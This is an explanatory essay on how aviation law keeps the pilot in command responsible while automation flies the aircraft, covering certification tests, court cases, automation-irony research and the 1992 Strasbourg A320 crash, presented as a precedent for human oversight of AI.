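# Pilot-in-command authority under flight automation as a precedent for human oversight of AI

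## What a pilot in command is and what the automation does

The pilot in command is the one pilot with final authority over a flight and responsibility for its safety. On an airliner that person is the captain, whom the operator (the airline or other organisation that runs the flight) designates. Autopilots and computers now do most of the flying, but aviation law still makes one person responsible for all of it. Employers and regulators who want a person to stay answerable for the output of artificial intelligence (AI) are asking for something airlines have practised for decades.

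### The legal rule

Under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, wording current in June 2026). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules as far as needed to deal with the emergency. The pilot must send a written report of the deviation if the regulator asks for one.

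The permission to break rules has limits. In *The Pilot in Command and the FARS*, Speciale and Venhuizen (2007) reviewed decisions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and hears pilots' appeals against penalties. They found that a pilot can claim the exemption without having declared an emergency over the radio, but that the board does not excuse a pilot who created the emergency.

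The common reference for international flying is *Rules of the Air* (2005), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It is Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 2, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for operating it by the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". This applies to a captain who is watching either the co-pilot or an autopilot fly. Airliners carry equipment that advises the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, but under Annex 2 the pilot remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including a manoeuvre based on that advice.

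Airline flights are also subject to 14 CFR 121.533, a rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It makes the airline responsible for operational control, and the captain and a dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight. The dispatcher is a licensed specialist on the ground who helps plan the flight and follows its progress. During the flight, the captain commands the aircraft and crew and is responsible for the safety of the people and cargo on board. The captain has authority "without limitation" over the other crew members, even without a licence to do their jobs, so the rule does not require a commander to be qualified for every task under his or her command.

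### A ship's master in the air

In a 2018 column for AIN, an aviation trade publication, the pilot Stuart Lau traced the powers of the pilot in command to those of the ship's captain, the single unquestioned commander of a vessel far from help. According to Lau, aviation had little need for such a figure until flying boats began to carry crews of several people.

Lawyers had compared aircraft commanders to ship captains earlier. Maimani's *The Legal Status of the Aircraft Commander* describes scholars who built theories of air law largely out of maritime law when there was hardly any air traffic to regulate. The clearest example is the *Pan American convention on commercial aviation* (1928), which the American republics signed in Havana. It gave an aircraft commander rights and duties "analogous to those of the captain of a merchant steamer" until a country wrote regulations of its own.

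This did not lead to a treaty devoted to the commander. A committee of legal experts took up the subject in 1926, adopted a draft provisionally in 1931 and a revised one in 1947, and handed the project to ICAO, whose legal committee raised and lowered its priority for decades. According to Maimani, the draft's provisions ended up spread across other agreements, with the largest share in the annexes to the Chicago Convention. The US rule has changed little since the 1930s, according to the column in AIN.

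### Authority, control and liability

Maritime law also has a case of command without control. In some harbours a ship must take on a local pilot, who directs it through the channel. *Responsibility and Accountability in Maritime Law* explains that this pilot controls the ship's navigation but does not command the ship, because a ship can have only one master at a time.

The same separation applies in the cockpit. Authority is the right to decide. Control is the task of moving the aircraft, whether a person or a machine does it. Liability is the penalty someone faces afterwards, whether damages, a suspended licence or a criminal sentence. A captain who engages the autopilot keeps the authority but hands over much of the control. How much liability the captain keeps is harder to determine and depends on who is judging.

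In the regulator's view, a pilot who relies on other people's work keeps much of the responsibility for it. Speciale and Venhuizen recount a case the NTSB decided in 1984, in which an FAA inspector in Miami found defects in a forty-year-old cargo aircraft. The pilot, Hanley, took it to a repair station on his employer's instructions, heard that the repairs were complete, inspected the aircraft, saw the work noted in the log and flew. The repair station had not finished the work. The board accepted that Hanley had behaved reasonably and cut his suspension from sixty days to ten, but it upheld the finding of a violation.

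The board sometimes excuses a captain who relied on a colleague, under a test that it narrowed in 1992. The task must have been the colleague's responsibility, and the captain must have had no independent duty or ability to check it and no reason to doubt that it was done properly. Some safety specialists told Speciale and Venhuizen that such a strict test could push crews back towards the cockpit culture of the 1970s and 1980s, when everyone assumed that the captain was right and the first officer was merely a backup.

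Civil and criminal liability work differently. The Warsaw Convention, an older treaty, capped what airlines owed, and Maimani observes that claimants might sue the commander instead to get around the cap. Choi (2025) points out in *Criminal Liability of Pilots in Aviation Accident Cases* that criminal cases depend on national law because no international mechanism exists to prosecute them. Choi also cautions that pilots feature in so many accident inquiries partly because they are physically there operating the aircraft, and that their presence does not prove fault.

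### Who else has a hand in the decision

A captain has final authority, but several other parties shape what the captain can decide. Under the FAA's airline rule, the dispatcher must cancel or re-plan a flight if either the dispatcher or the captain believes it cannot operate safely, so each has something close to a veto. For charter flights, the airline's director of operations takes the dispatcher's place and may delegate the work of starting, diverting or ending a flight, but not the responsibility for it.

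Air traffic controllers assign routes, heights and headings, which a pilot must follow except in an emergency or when responding to a collision warning. If a controller's error was the main cause of a violation, the NTSB may excuse the pilot. But a pilot can lose that excuse through bad luck. In a case from 1999, a Northwest Airlines pilot acted on an instruction meant for another aircraft. He read it back, which is how controllers catch such mistakes, but the other crew's transmission blocked his. The NTSB cleared him, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision.

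Long before departure, the manufacturer has decided what the automation can do and how the crew can override it (stop, disconnect or overpower it). The regulator has approved that design and restricted its use, and the airline has written the procedures its crews follow. The captain is left to make the decisions in flight. Lau's column in AIN gives a practical reason for this division: there is time to consult a dispatcher or anyone else on the ground, but there may be none in the air.

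### One flight, from gate to landing

In *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, Barry (2018) analysed a year of recordings from one fleet of Airbus A319s, which are short-haul jets with two pilots. The recordings covered about 14,000 flights, with an average time in the air of just under 72 minutes.

At the gate, the pilots load the route, weights and forecast winds into the flight management system. This computer stores the route and performance data and sends targets to the autopilot and automatic throttle. One pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring", who handles the radio, reads checklists and watches for errors. They commonly swap these roles on the next flight, but the pilot in command stays the same.

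The pilot flying makes the take-off by hand, setting the engine power and pulling back on a small stick at a speed the crew has worked out beforehand. The A319 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, so the stick sends the pilot's inputs to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. "Manual" flying in such an aircraft means that the autopilot is off, but the pilot's inputs still pass through software.

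Soon after lift-off, the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which moves the flight controls to hold or reach targets such as heading, altitude or descent rate. The automatic throttle adjusts engine power to hold the chosen speed. The FAA bars autopilot use below 500 feet after take-off unless it has approved a lower height, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Many pilots wait longer than they have to. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane*, an airline pilot whose company minimum was 200 feet could not recall anyone engaging the autopilot that low.

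From this point the pilots fly mainly by choosing targets. They can let the flight management system supply the targets, so that the aircraft follows the stored route, or they can set a heading, speed or altitude themselves on a panel in front of them. Each choice selects a mode, a setting that determines what the automation is meant to do, and the pilots have to keep track of which modes are active.

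In the cruise the autopilot is effectively compulsory. Controllers separate high-flying aircraft by only 1,000 feet vertically, and for that reason crews must have the autopilot on above 28,000 feet, according to The Points Guy's *Meet George*. The pilots compare the fuel remaining with the plan, check the weather at the destination, talk to controllers and steer around storms by changing the target heading.

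The flight management system calculates where the descent should begin. Near a busy airport, controllers often override parts of the stored plan with their own headings and speeds, which the pilots enter on the panel one after another. The pilots also extend the flaps and lower the landing gear. If the visibility is reasonable, the pilot flying usually disconnects the autopilot with a button and lands by hand. In fog, at a suitably equipped airport, the autopilot can land the aircraft while the crew watches, ready to abandon the landing.

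Pilots flew by hand for less than seven minutes and twenty seconds on 95 per cent of the flights in Barry's sample, and for just four minutes on nearly 80 per cent. The average flight lasted 72 minutes, so these times are about 10 per cent and 6 per cent of a flight. The sample covers one short-haul fleet, and the share would be far smaller on a ten-hour flight because take-off and landing take no longer. The Office of Inspector General reported an FAA estimate that crews use automation for 90 per cent of the time in flight.

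Minutes of hand-flying are a poor measure of what pilots contribute, though. Barry notes the argument that an autopilot frees the crew to keep a better watch on navigation, traffic and the state of the aircraft. Keeping watch is work, and crews can fail at it. The Office of Inspector General cites a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. The NTSB chose accidents in which the crew played a part, so the figure shows that monitoring errors are common in such accidents but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights.

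### Licences and repeated checks

To command an airliner, a captain needs a type rating as well as a pilot's licence. A type rating covers one model of aircraft or a group of very similar ones. The Boeing 757 and 767 are quite different sizes but share a rating because their cockpits are nearly identical. The rating is part of the US legal definition of a pilot in command. The FAA also requires pilots to be trained, tested and proficient on every aircraft they operate, including its automation.

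Airlines add experience requirements. According to Choi, Korean Air requires 1,000 flying hours to join, then more than five years as a co-pilot, 4,000 hours and over 350 take-offs and landings before promotion to captain.

Airline captains are tested throughout their careers. Under the standard US airline rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every year and take either another check or an approved simulator course every six months. A check pilot also observes the captain on an ordinary flight once a year. Captains who fail a proficiency check cannot return to airline flying until they have corrected the problem. Simulator sessions include compulsory manual flying, and the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, lists that requirement among the main reasons most pilots still hand-fly some part of each flight.

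### How often the machinery may fail

Regulators test the equipment by a different method. Before they certify an airliner, its manufacturer has to work out what each possible system failure would do to the flight, and show that the worse effects are correspondingly rarer. US and European guidance for large aircraft sets these limits:

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
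|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins or increased crew workload, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too stretched to work reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

Regulators derived the last number from past experience, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing roughly a tenth of these accidents. That gave a target of one in ten million for all systems together. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the target among them. At the resulting rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have any particular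 one of these failures about once in 330 years on average. The manufacturer must also show that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

The class of a failure depends partly on what the crew can do about it, so an autopilot that disconnects with a clear warning is a modest problem as long as a competent pilot takes over. The probabilities do not cover software design errors, because no one can assign them a credible failure rate. Regulators instead demand more rigorous development and testing where an error would do more harm.

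A pilot in command is responsible for a flight that automation mostly flies, much as a professional who signs off on AI output is responsible for work that the AI mostly did. What has made the pilot's responsibility more than a formality?

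## Autopilots arrive and responsibility stays with the pilot, 1913 to 1983

Lawrence Sperry's automatic pilot made its first successful flight in New York in 1913, thirteen years before Congress began to regulate aviation. A gyroscope sensed the aircraft's position, and an electric motor moved the cables attached to the control surfaces. The device controlled two of the aircraft's three axes of rotation and left the third to the pilot.

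Newspapers promised much more. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) is a history of who has been held responsible for autopilots. It quotes a 1914 headline that someone had invented the long-sought stabiliser "at last", and one from 1916 that a similar device "makes airships foolproof". Readers were eager for such claims because flying was extremely dangerous. One New York politician responded to an early proposed law to regulate it by saying that a man who wanted to kill himself should be allowed to.

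The autopilots of the 1920s and 1930s did little more than keep an aircraft straight, according to *Failsafe?* (Hochman, 2016), a law thesis on automation and liability. Later electric models could follow radio beams, including those that lead down to a runway. Airlines did not widely adopt autopilots until the 1950s and 1960s.

By 1946 reporters were describing the pilot as nearly redundant. That year the Chicago Daily Tribune reported that with new equipment the pilot would only have to monitor the machinery from take-off until the aircraft stopped at its destination. The next year a US military transport, controlled by a program on punched cards, flew across the Atlantic from Newfoundland to England and landed itself. Time magazine called the equipment "the Brain". The crew checked the course and watched the instruments, but most of them had little to do and played cards and read books.

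Meanwhile, airlines advertised their pilots' skill as a reason to feel safe, even as the public read that machines were replacing pilots. After the war, airlines dressed crews in military-style uniforms and adopted the nautical titles of captain and first officer, and the pilots' union published a code of ethics that stressed maturity and caution.

### The certification bargain

The FAA had traditionally approved autopilots as "conveniences to reduce flightcrew workload" that did not relieve the crew of any responsibility for the flight path, according to *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement it first proposed in 1999. The agency's tests therefore dealt mainly with what happened to the aircraft when the autopilot failed.

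In effect, the regulator let manufacturers install an autopilot that sometimes failed, provided that the pilot could quickly take back control and the aircraft would still be flyable. The US rule for small aircraft, which Elish and Hwang quote, let manufacturers meet the first condition in either of two ways. The pilots could disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", or one pilot could overpower it by force on the controls. The current airliner rule, *Flight guidance system* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is stricter. It requires a disconnect control for each pilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, and the autopilot must not create a hazard if the crew applies force to the controls to override it.

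For the second condition, the airliner rule contains no number. A failure must not endanger the aircraft, assuming that the pilot starts to correct it within "a reasonable period of time". The numbers come from FAA guidance, beginning with *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), which set out a test that manufacturers could use:

1. The testers feed into the autopilot the worst signal that any single failure could produce.
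2. The pilot notices that something is wrong, from the movement of the aircraft or its controls or from a reliable warning.
3. The pilot then waits before doing anything. The wait is three seconds in a normal climb, cruise or descent, and one second in a turn or on a low approach to land.
4. The pilot disconnects or overpowers the autopilot and returns to normal flight without overstressing the aircraft, exceeding its speed limits or straying dangerously from its path.

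To make the tests realistic, the FAA did not let anyone warn the pilot that a fault was coming during an approach. For older airliners that had no disconnect button on the control wheel, the agency limited the force a pilot would need to overpower the autopilot, for example to 50 pounds to raise or lower the nose. It kept the same delays when it revised the guidance in 1968.

### Where the three seconds came from

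In 1965 the FAA gave two reasons for the delays but cited no experiment. It had accepted a three-second delay when approving earlier airliners, and operating procedures required at least one pilot to watch the aircraft and the autopilot at all times.

The aviation law specialists Cooling and Herbers (1983) wrote in *Considerations in Autopilot Litigation* that no available study supported either figure. Three decades later, Elish and Hwang knew of none. The FAA researchers Beringer and Harris (1997) report in *Automation in General Aviation* a suggestion from within the agency that the times came from a 1960s Air Force study of airline pilots. If so, the study must date from early in the decade, because by October 1965 the FAA was already calling three seconds its past practice.

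A larger problem than the missing studies is that the three-second delay starts only when the pilot recognises the failure. A pilot who takes a minute to notice it still gets three seconds after that. The delay allows for a slow response to a known fault, but not for slow recognition by a pilot who has stopped paying attention to the instruments after hours of watching a reliable machine.

The FAA conceded much of this in its later policy statement, where it described an incident on an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet. The crew noticed warning lights for the navigation system, checked the other instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank. They lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. The investigation, which began in 1991, showed that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew might barely feel it.

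Ice can produce a similar surprise without any fault in the autopilot. As ice builds up on the wings, the autopilot compensates, and a pilot who is not holding the controls cannot feel them changing. When the autopilot can no longer correct enough, it disconnects, and the pilot suddenly has to hand-fly an aircraft that is out of balance and close to losing lift. The FAA concluded that crews could not reliably detect bad autopilot behaviour from the feel and sound of the aircraft alone, and asked for earlier warnings.

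One commenter objected that crews would come to depend on the new warnings and watch less closely. The FAA replied that the warnings supplemented a vigilant crew and that pilots sometimes miss even obvious signs of trouble. The reply is reasonable, but the commenter had identified a real difficulty. The FAA's case for the delays depended on constant human attention, and each aid that made up for lapses in attention also gave the crew less reason to stay attentive.

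Beringer and Harris tested the time limits on pilots of light aircraft. Testers at the time commonly allowed four seconds for an obvious failure, one for noticing it and three for waiting. Beringer and Harris put volunteers in a simulator, told them the study concerned the routine use of autopilots, and then made the autopilot fail. In their first experiment, one fault rolled the aircraft past the bank angle the autopilot was meant to hold. The 18 pilots whose first response was to disconnect the autopilot took 5.9 seconds on average. Ten others fought or steered the aircraft with the autopilot still engaged, and took about 26 seconds to switch it off. When a subtler fault slowly raised the nose, three pilots never worked out what was wrong and flew against the autopilot.

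In that first experiment, all but one of the 29 pilots kept the aircraft within its limits despite slow reactions. But the second experiment included a more dangerous fault, in which the trim, which holds the nose up or down without pressure on the controls, moved steadily towards nose-down. Thirteen of the 24 pilots failed to recover, and their simulations ended with the aircraft about to hit the ground or flying too fast.

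These results do not transfer directly to airliners. The volunteers flew alone, no rule required them to train on an autopilot before using one, and the simulated autopilot stayed engaged during the trim fault, although the real model would have disconnected. A trained airline crew with one pilot assigned to monitoring should do better. Still, every volunteer in both experiments knew that a pilot could overpower the autopilot by hand, so the results show that a pilot can understand an override, have it within reach, and still not use it in time. Assumptions about reaction time became an issue again after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

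### Three kinds of defendant

Lawsuits centered on autopilots began in the 1950s, as the equipment became standard. Passengers usually sued the airline, even when they suspected the autopilot was at fault.

The facts of *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968) are close to what the certification tests anticipated. In March 1961 an airliner out of Los Angeles was levelling off near 27,000 feet when its crew engaged the autopilot's altitude hold and the nose dropped. The co-pilot disconnected the autopilot at once and the captain took over by hand. The override worked as intended, but the movement, which felt slight in the cockpit, was stronger in the rear, where it threw a passenger, Marion Nelson, about and injured her.

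The autopilot had malfunctioned the day before, and mechanics had replaced one of its components as a precaution. They replaced more components after the accident, but the aircraft still pitched violently up and down on a test flight the next day. No witness at the trial could identify the defect.

The trial judge found that the airline had not been careless, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the decision. An accident of this type does not normally happen without negligence, so the airline needed evidence to rebut the inference that it had been negligent. As a public carrier, it also owed its passengers the utmost care. It had good evidence about the crew's flying and the flight engineer's checks before departure. But it lost because it had called none of the maintenance mechanics, and the engineer admitted that his checks would catch most malfunctions but not all.

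The ruling in *Nelson* was about negligence, although Elish and Hwang present it as a case of strict liability, in which a defendant pays without proof of fault. The passengers' lawyers argued strict liability on appeal, but the court refused to consider it because they had not raised it at trial.

The court relied partly on *Roberts v. Trans World Airlines* (1964), which did not involve autopilots. A jet had failed to stop on a wet runway in Kansas City, and the airline showed that its crew had followed the approved procedures. The judges answered that the procedures themselves might be at fault and that the airline owed its passengers a duty to write them carefully, so it could be liable even if the crew did everything correctly.

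Pilots fared worse in two light-aircraft cases that Elish and Hwang summarise. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed while trying to land in the turbulent wake of a large jet. Air traffic controllers were accused of giving the pilot improper instructions, but the court found that the pilot had caused the crash by misusing his instruments and leaving off the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, a pilot changed course because of bad weather, flew into cloud by hand and spiralled into the ground. The court again blamed the pilot, for entering cloud without the autopilot, and cleared the controller.

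Under these two rulings, a pilot can be at fault for trusting the automation too much or too little, and may learn which only after an accident. Final authority includes the right to switch the automation off, but a court may later decide that a careful pilot would have left it on.

Manufacturers were harder to hold liable. *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) followed the unexplained crash of a passenger aircraft into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had unknowingly switched off the autopilot because its maker, Bendix, had left a switch unguarded. Bendix's manual warned that the switch could be operated by accident if it was badly placed. The court accepted the design because the equipment gave warning after a careless press of the switch, even though it did not prevent one. On that reasoning, a manufacturer can protect itself from liability for a known hazard by describing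 it in the manual.

In *Federal Insurance v. Piper*, by contrast, a federal appeals court upheld a jury verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer for strict liability and for breach of an implied warranty, an unwritten promise that a product is fit for use. The plaintiffs had enough evidence that the autopilot was engaged during the flight and malfunctioned when it was time to disengage it. Such evidence rarely survives a crash. Specialists told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers, which fight every case, rarely settle, and admit no fault when they do.

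### How well the cases fit the thesis

Elish and Hwang argue that control of the aircraft moved to machines while responsibility stayed with the crew. Engineers and reporters credited automation with making flight safe, but when something went wrong, regulators, investigators and courts looked first at the pilot. Elish and Hwang call the pilot a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for decisions spread across a system. Elish later coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. One explanation they offer is that a finding of pilot error suits everyone except the pilot. Writing with driverless cars in mind, they wanted the law to apply to the designers of automated systems as well as the people who run them.

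Their best evidence comes from outside the courts. The FAA kept the pilot in command responsible however much of the flying the autopilot did. Accident investigators also tended to hold the pilot responsible. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off in 1934, the government's investigators named pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. They also reported that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it burned. Jerome Lederer, a prominent accident investigator, argued in 1974 that the label "pilot error" explained very little. He wanted separate categories, including one for pilot error induced by the aircraft's design.

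The court cases support the thesis less well, and Elish and Hwang call them mixed. In *Nelson* the autopilot was flying and failed, so under the thesis the crew should have taken the blame. Yet the court did not fault the crew and looked to the mechanics instead. In *Piper* the manufacturer lost. In the two cases where courts did blame a pilot, the autopilot was off. Those pilots had both control and responsibility, so their cases cannot show the two being separated. They do show that courts had begun to treat use of the autopilot as part of careful flying. *Goldsmith* fits the thesis best, because the court placed the risk of a poorly protected switch on the people who might bump it.

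Five cases are a small sample, and settlements leave no ruling to count. In *Klein*, the defendant was the government, so blaming the pilot defeated a claim against the controllers without requiring the pilot to pay anyone. The evidence still supports a narrower version of the thesis. Between the 1960s and the early 1980s, the pilot was responsible by default in regulations and accident reports. In court, the airline often shared that responsibility or bore it instead, and the manufacturer was liable mainly when someone could prove a specific malfunction.

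### Landing in fog

Certification required that the pilot have time to step in if the autopilot failed, and during a landing approach that time depended on height. Under the 1965 guidance, testers simulated failures and recorded how far the aircraft sank below its proper path after each one. They used the worst result to calculate the lowest height at which a crew could safely leave the autopilot on.

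This method cannot work for an automatic landing, because the autopilot stays on all the way to the runway and there is no height left to lose. The captain also cannot take over and land by hand if fog hides the runway. The equipment therefore has to be reliable enough to complete the landing without the captain's help.

The FAA's rules for these landings limit what the captain can do while the autopilot is flying. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the agency's current guidance on autopilots, repeats a criterion for Category III landings, the class for the poorest visibility. While the autopilot is engaged, the only way to change the aircraft's path should be to start an automatic go-around, in which the automation abandons the landing and climbs away. The captain can no longer set a new heading or altitude, as they can during the rest of the flight.

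The captain still has the disconnect button and the legal authority to press it, but pressing it would leave the crew flying by hand, very low, with little or nothing to see outside. In practice, the captain decides whether to begin the approach, monitors the equipment, and decides whether to abandon the landing.

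## Mode confusion in computerised cockpits, 1980 to 2000

During the 1980s the captain became a supervisor for most of the flight, not only during automatic landings. Microprocessors were by then small and cheap enough for designers to automate almost any cockpit task, and high fuel prices gave airlines a reason to pay for automation. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) cites an analysis that found a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise a large US airline's profits by 23 per cent.

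Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA thought designers should ask whether to automate a cockpit function, rather than whether they could. They suspected that airliners might already be more automated than was best.

Cockpit automation can take over control, leaving the pilot to monitor the machine, or it can take over monitoring and sound an alarm when the pilot makes a mistake. A cockpit can have a lot of one kind and little of the other.

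Automated monitoring had a good record. From the mid-1970s, large US airliners had to carry a ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when the aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. In the five years before 1975, US crews flew airworthy aircraft into the ground an average of 2.8 times a year. From 1979 to 1989 they did so three times in total, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a case study of a French crash described below.

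Automated control had a mixed record. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami left the autopilot holding 2,000 feet while they investigated a landing gear light. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades. An altitude alert had sounded in the cockpit. An airline training manager told Wiener and Curry that good first officers became complacent after only eight or nine months on a highly automated jet. The airline had to double their en-route training time before they could command an older type of aircraft.

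Wiener and Curry were particularly concerned about moderately reliable equipment. Crews expect trouble from a device that often fails, and they practise dealing with it. A device that fails occasionally can seem as dependable as one that almost never does, so the crew may not be able to cope when it breaks down.

Few people had planned for the pilot to become a supervisor. Manufacturers wanted to reduce workload, make flying more accurate and operate wide-body jets without a flight engineer, the third crew member who managed the aircraft's systems. NASA called the result an "inadvertent change in the pilot's role", according to FlightGlobal.

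### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge stated these worries in general terms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), taking most of her examples from factories and power plants and a few from cockpits. She began with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator from the system. The designer automates everything possible and leaves the rest to the operator. The leftover tasks were never meant to form a sensible job, and most consist of watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

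Taking over requires skill and knowledge, and both fade without practice. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again at running the process by hand. Yet operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

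The operator also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand often came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over can't do this and must act on very little information. The FAA's autopilot tests assumed that a pilot would start to act within three seconds of recognising a failure.

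Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some employers made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

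If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, even a perfectly attentive monitor cannot check each decision as it happens. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, but the designers brought in the computer because they thought human judgement was inadequate for the task. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

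In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. An autopilot can hide ice building up on the wings in this way. Her last irony was that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice.

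Bainbridge reported no new experiment, and parts of the argument fit a cockpit better than others. The half-hour limit came from studies of people waiting for rare signals, whereas pilots talk to controllers, change targets and check fuel, and have a colleague beside them. Wiener and Curry noted that laboratory studies of vigilance mostly tested perception, such as spotting a light, while a pilot has to combine several readings and do arithmetic. They left open whether that kind of monitoring also gets worse with time. Instructors had already seen manual skills fade, but researchers took decades to measure the loss carefully.

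### How a crew loses track of the mode

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with automation that fails. Crews in the new cockpits also got into trouble when the automation was working as designed, because they were mistaken about which mode it was in.

An autopilot mode is active when it is controlling the aircraft, and armed when it will become active without further action from the pilot once some condition is met. Suppose a crew at 10,000 feet sets a target altitude of 5,000 feet and tells the autopilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Vertical speed mode is active, and a mode that captures the target altitude is armed. Shortly before the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet, the capture mode takes over and gradually levels it. A third mode then holds the altitude, although the pilot selected only vertical speed mode.

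A mode change is convenient as long as the crew expects it, but a pilot can also cause one by accident. The NASA researcher Everett Palmer described a case in *"Oops, It Didn't Arm"* (1995). A crew in a simulator was climbing towards 5,000 feet, and the autopilot had begun to capture that altitude when the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The adjustment cancelled the capture, so the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet.

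Pilots learn about these changes mainly from the flight mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display. On the Airbus A320, a box appears around a new mode for ten seconds. French investigators calculated that a pilot could read the text only when looking within about two degrees of it. A pilot looking at the middle of the same screen might notice the box appear but would have to look up to read the text inside. A pilot looking at the navigation screen could miss the change.

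A reviewer in the Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* complained that autopilots had too many modes and that some changed without any pilot input. Some evidence suggests that the complexity itself caused the problem. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) describes a 2000 study in which Vakil and Hansman counted the possible paths through the automation of four Boeing models and found the logic for changing modes extremely complex. In a survey of 93 pilots, respondents identified these same mode changes as troublesome.

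### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The captain had planned a different approach, and a late change left the crew busy lining up with the runway, extending the flaps and landing gear, and starting down at the right place. They started down at the right place, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. About a minute later it hit a mountain. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

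The captain had told his co-pilot that the descent path would be 3.3 degrees. The autopilot could follow a descent in either of two modes, and the pilot set the target for both with the same knob and read it in the same window. The window showed "-3.3" for a descent of 3.3 degrees in flight path angle mode, and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in vertical speed mode.

At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,200 feet per minute. On a 3.3 degree path, it loses 5.8 feet of height for every 100 feet travelled, so it descends at about 880 feet per minute. At the same speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute is a path of about 12 degrees, nearly four times as steep.

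The flight recorders had not stored the mode, and neither pilot had mentioned it. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) therefore compares simulations of the descent in both modes with the recorded flight. In angle mode, even the steepest available setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. Vertical speed mode matched the recording much better, and the report concludes that it was almost certainly active.

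The commission was less sure why. The captain may have forgotten to change modes, or pressed the wrong button when he tried. The mode button was in the centre of the panel, well away from the knob, and an identical button with a different function was right next to the knob. Alternatively, he may have known that he was in vertical speed mode and dialled in "33" from memory because that was the number in his briefing. It rated both explanations "quite probable". The second would be an error about units rather than mode.

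The commission could not rule out a technical fault but considered it very unlikely. Eight months after the crash, a faulty control panel on another Air Inter A320 caused three abnormal descents or similar responses. It was the only such fault known in 1.4 million A320 flying hours.

In either case the crew had about a minute to notice. The captain had set his flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, to follow the autopilot's target. Because the aircraft was following that target too, the bars stayed centred, as they do when all is well. The vertical speed indicator turned amber about forty seconds before impact. Twenty-eight seconds before impact the captain extended the airbrakes, which suggests he had noticed the aircraft speeding up but did not ask why.

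Seven weeks earlier, the same captain had been flying another A320 when its rate of descent reached 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled the aircraft. He therefore had the authority and knowledge to do the same at Strasbourg, but apparently did not realise that he needed to.

The commission blamed several failings for this. The pilots had barely spoken to each other and had skipped many required checks. One had only 162 hours on the A320 and the other only 61. Research suggested pilots needed about 800 hours to understand the limits of their knowledge of such an aircraft. Air Inter had not installed a ground proximity warning system, because early versions gave many false alarms and French law did not require one.

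The commission could not show that the layout of the controls caused the accident, but it thought that the layout made such errors more likely and that the displays were poor at alerting a crew that had made one. From reported incidents, it estimated that crews made such an error and failed to notice it for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. Regulators would accept a component that failed that often only if the consequences were no worse than "major". But the failure calculations used to approve an airliner covered equipment and treated the crew largely as a safeguard.

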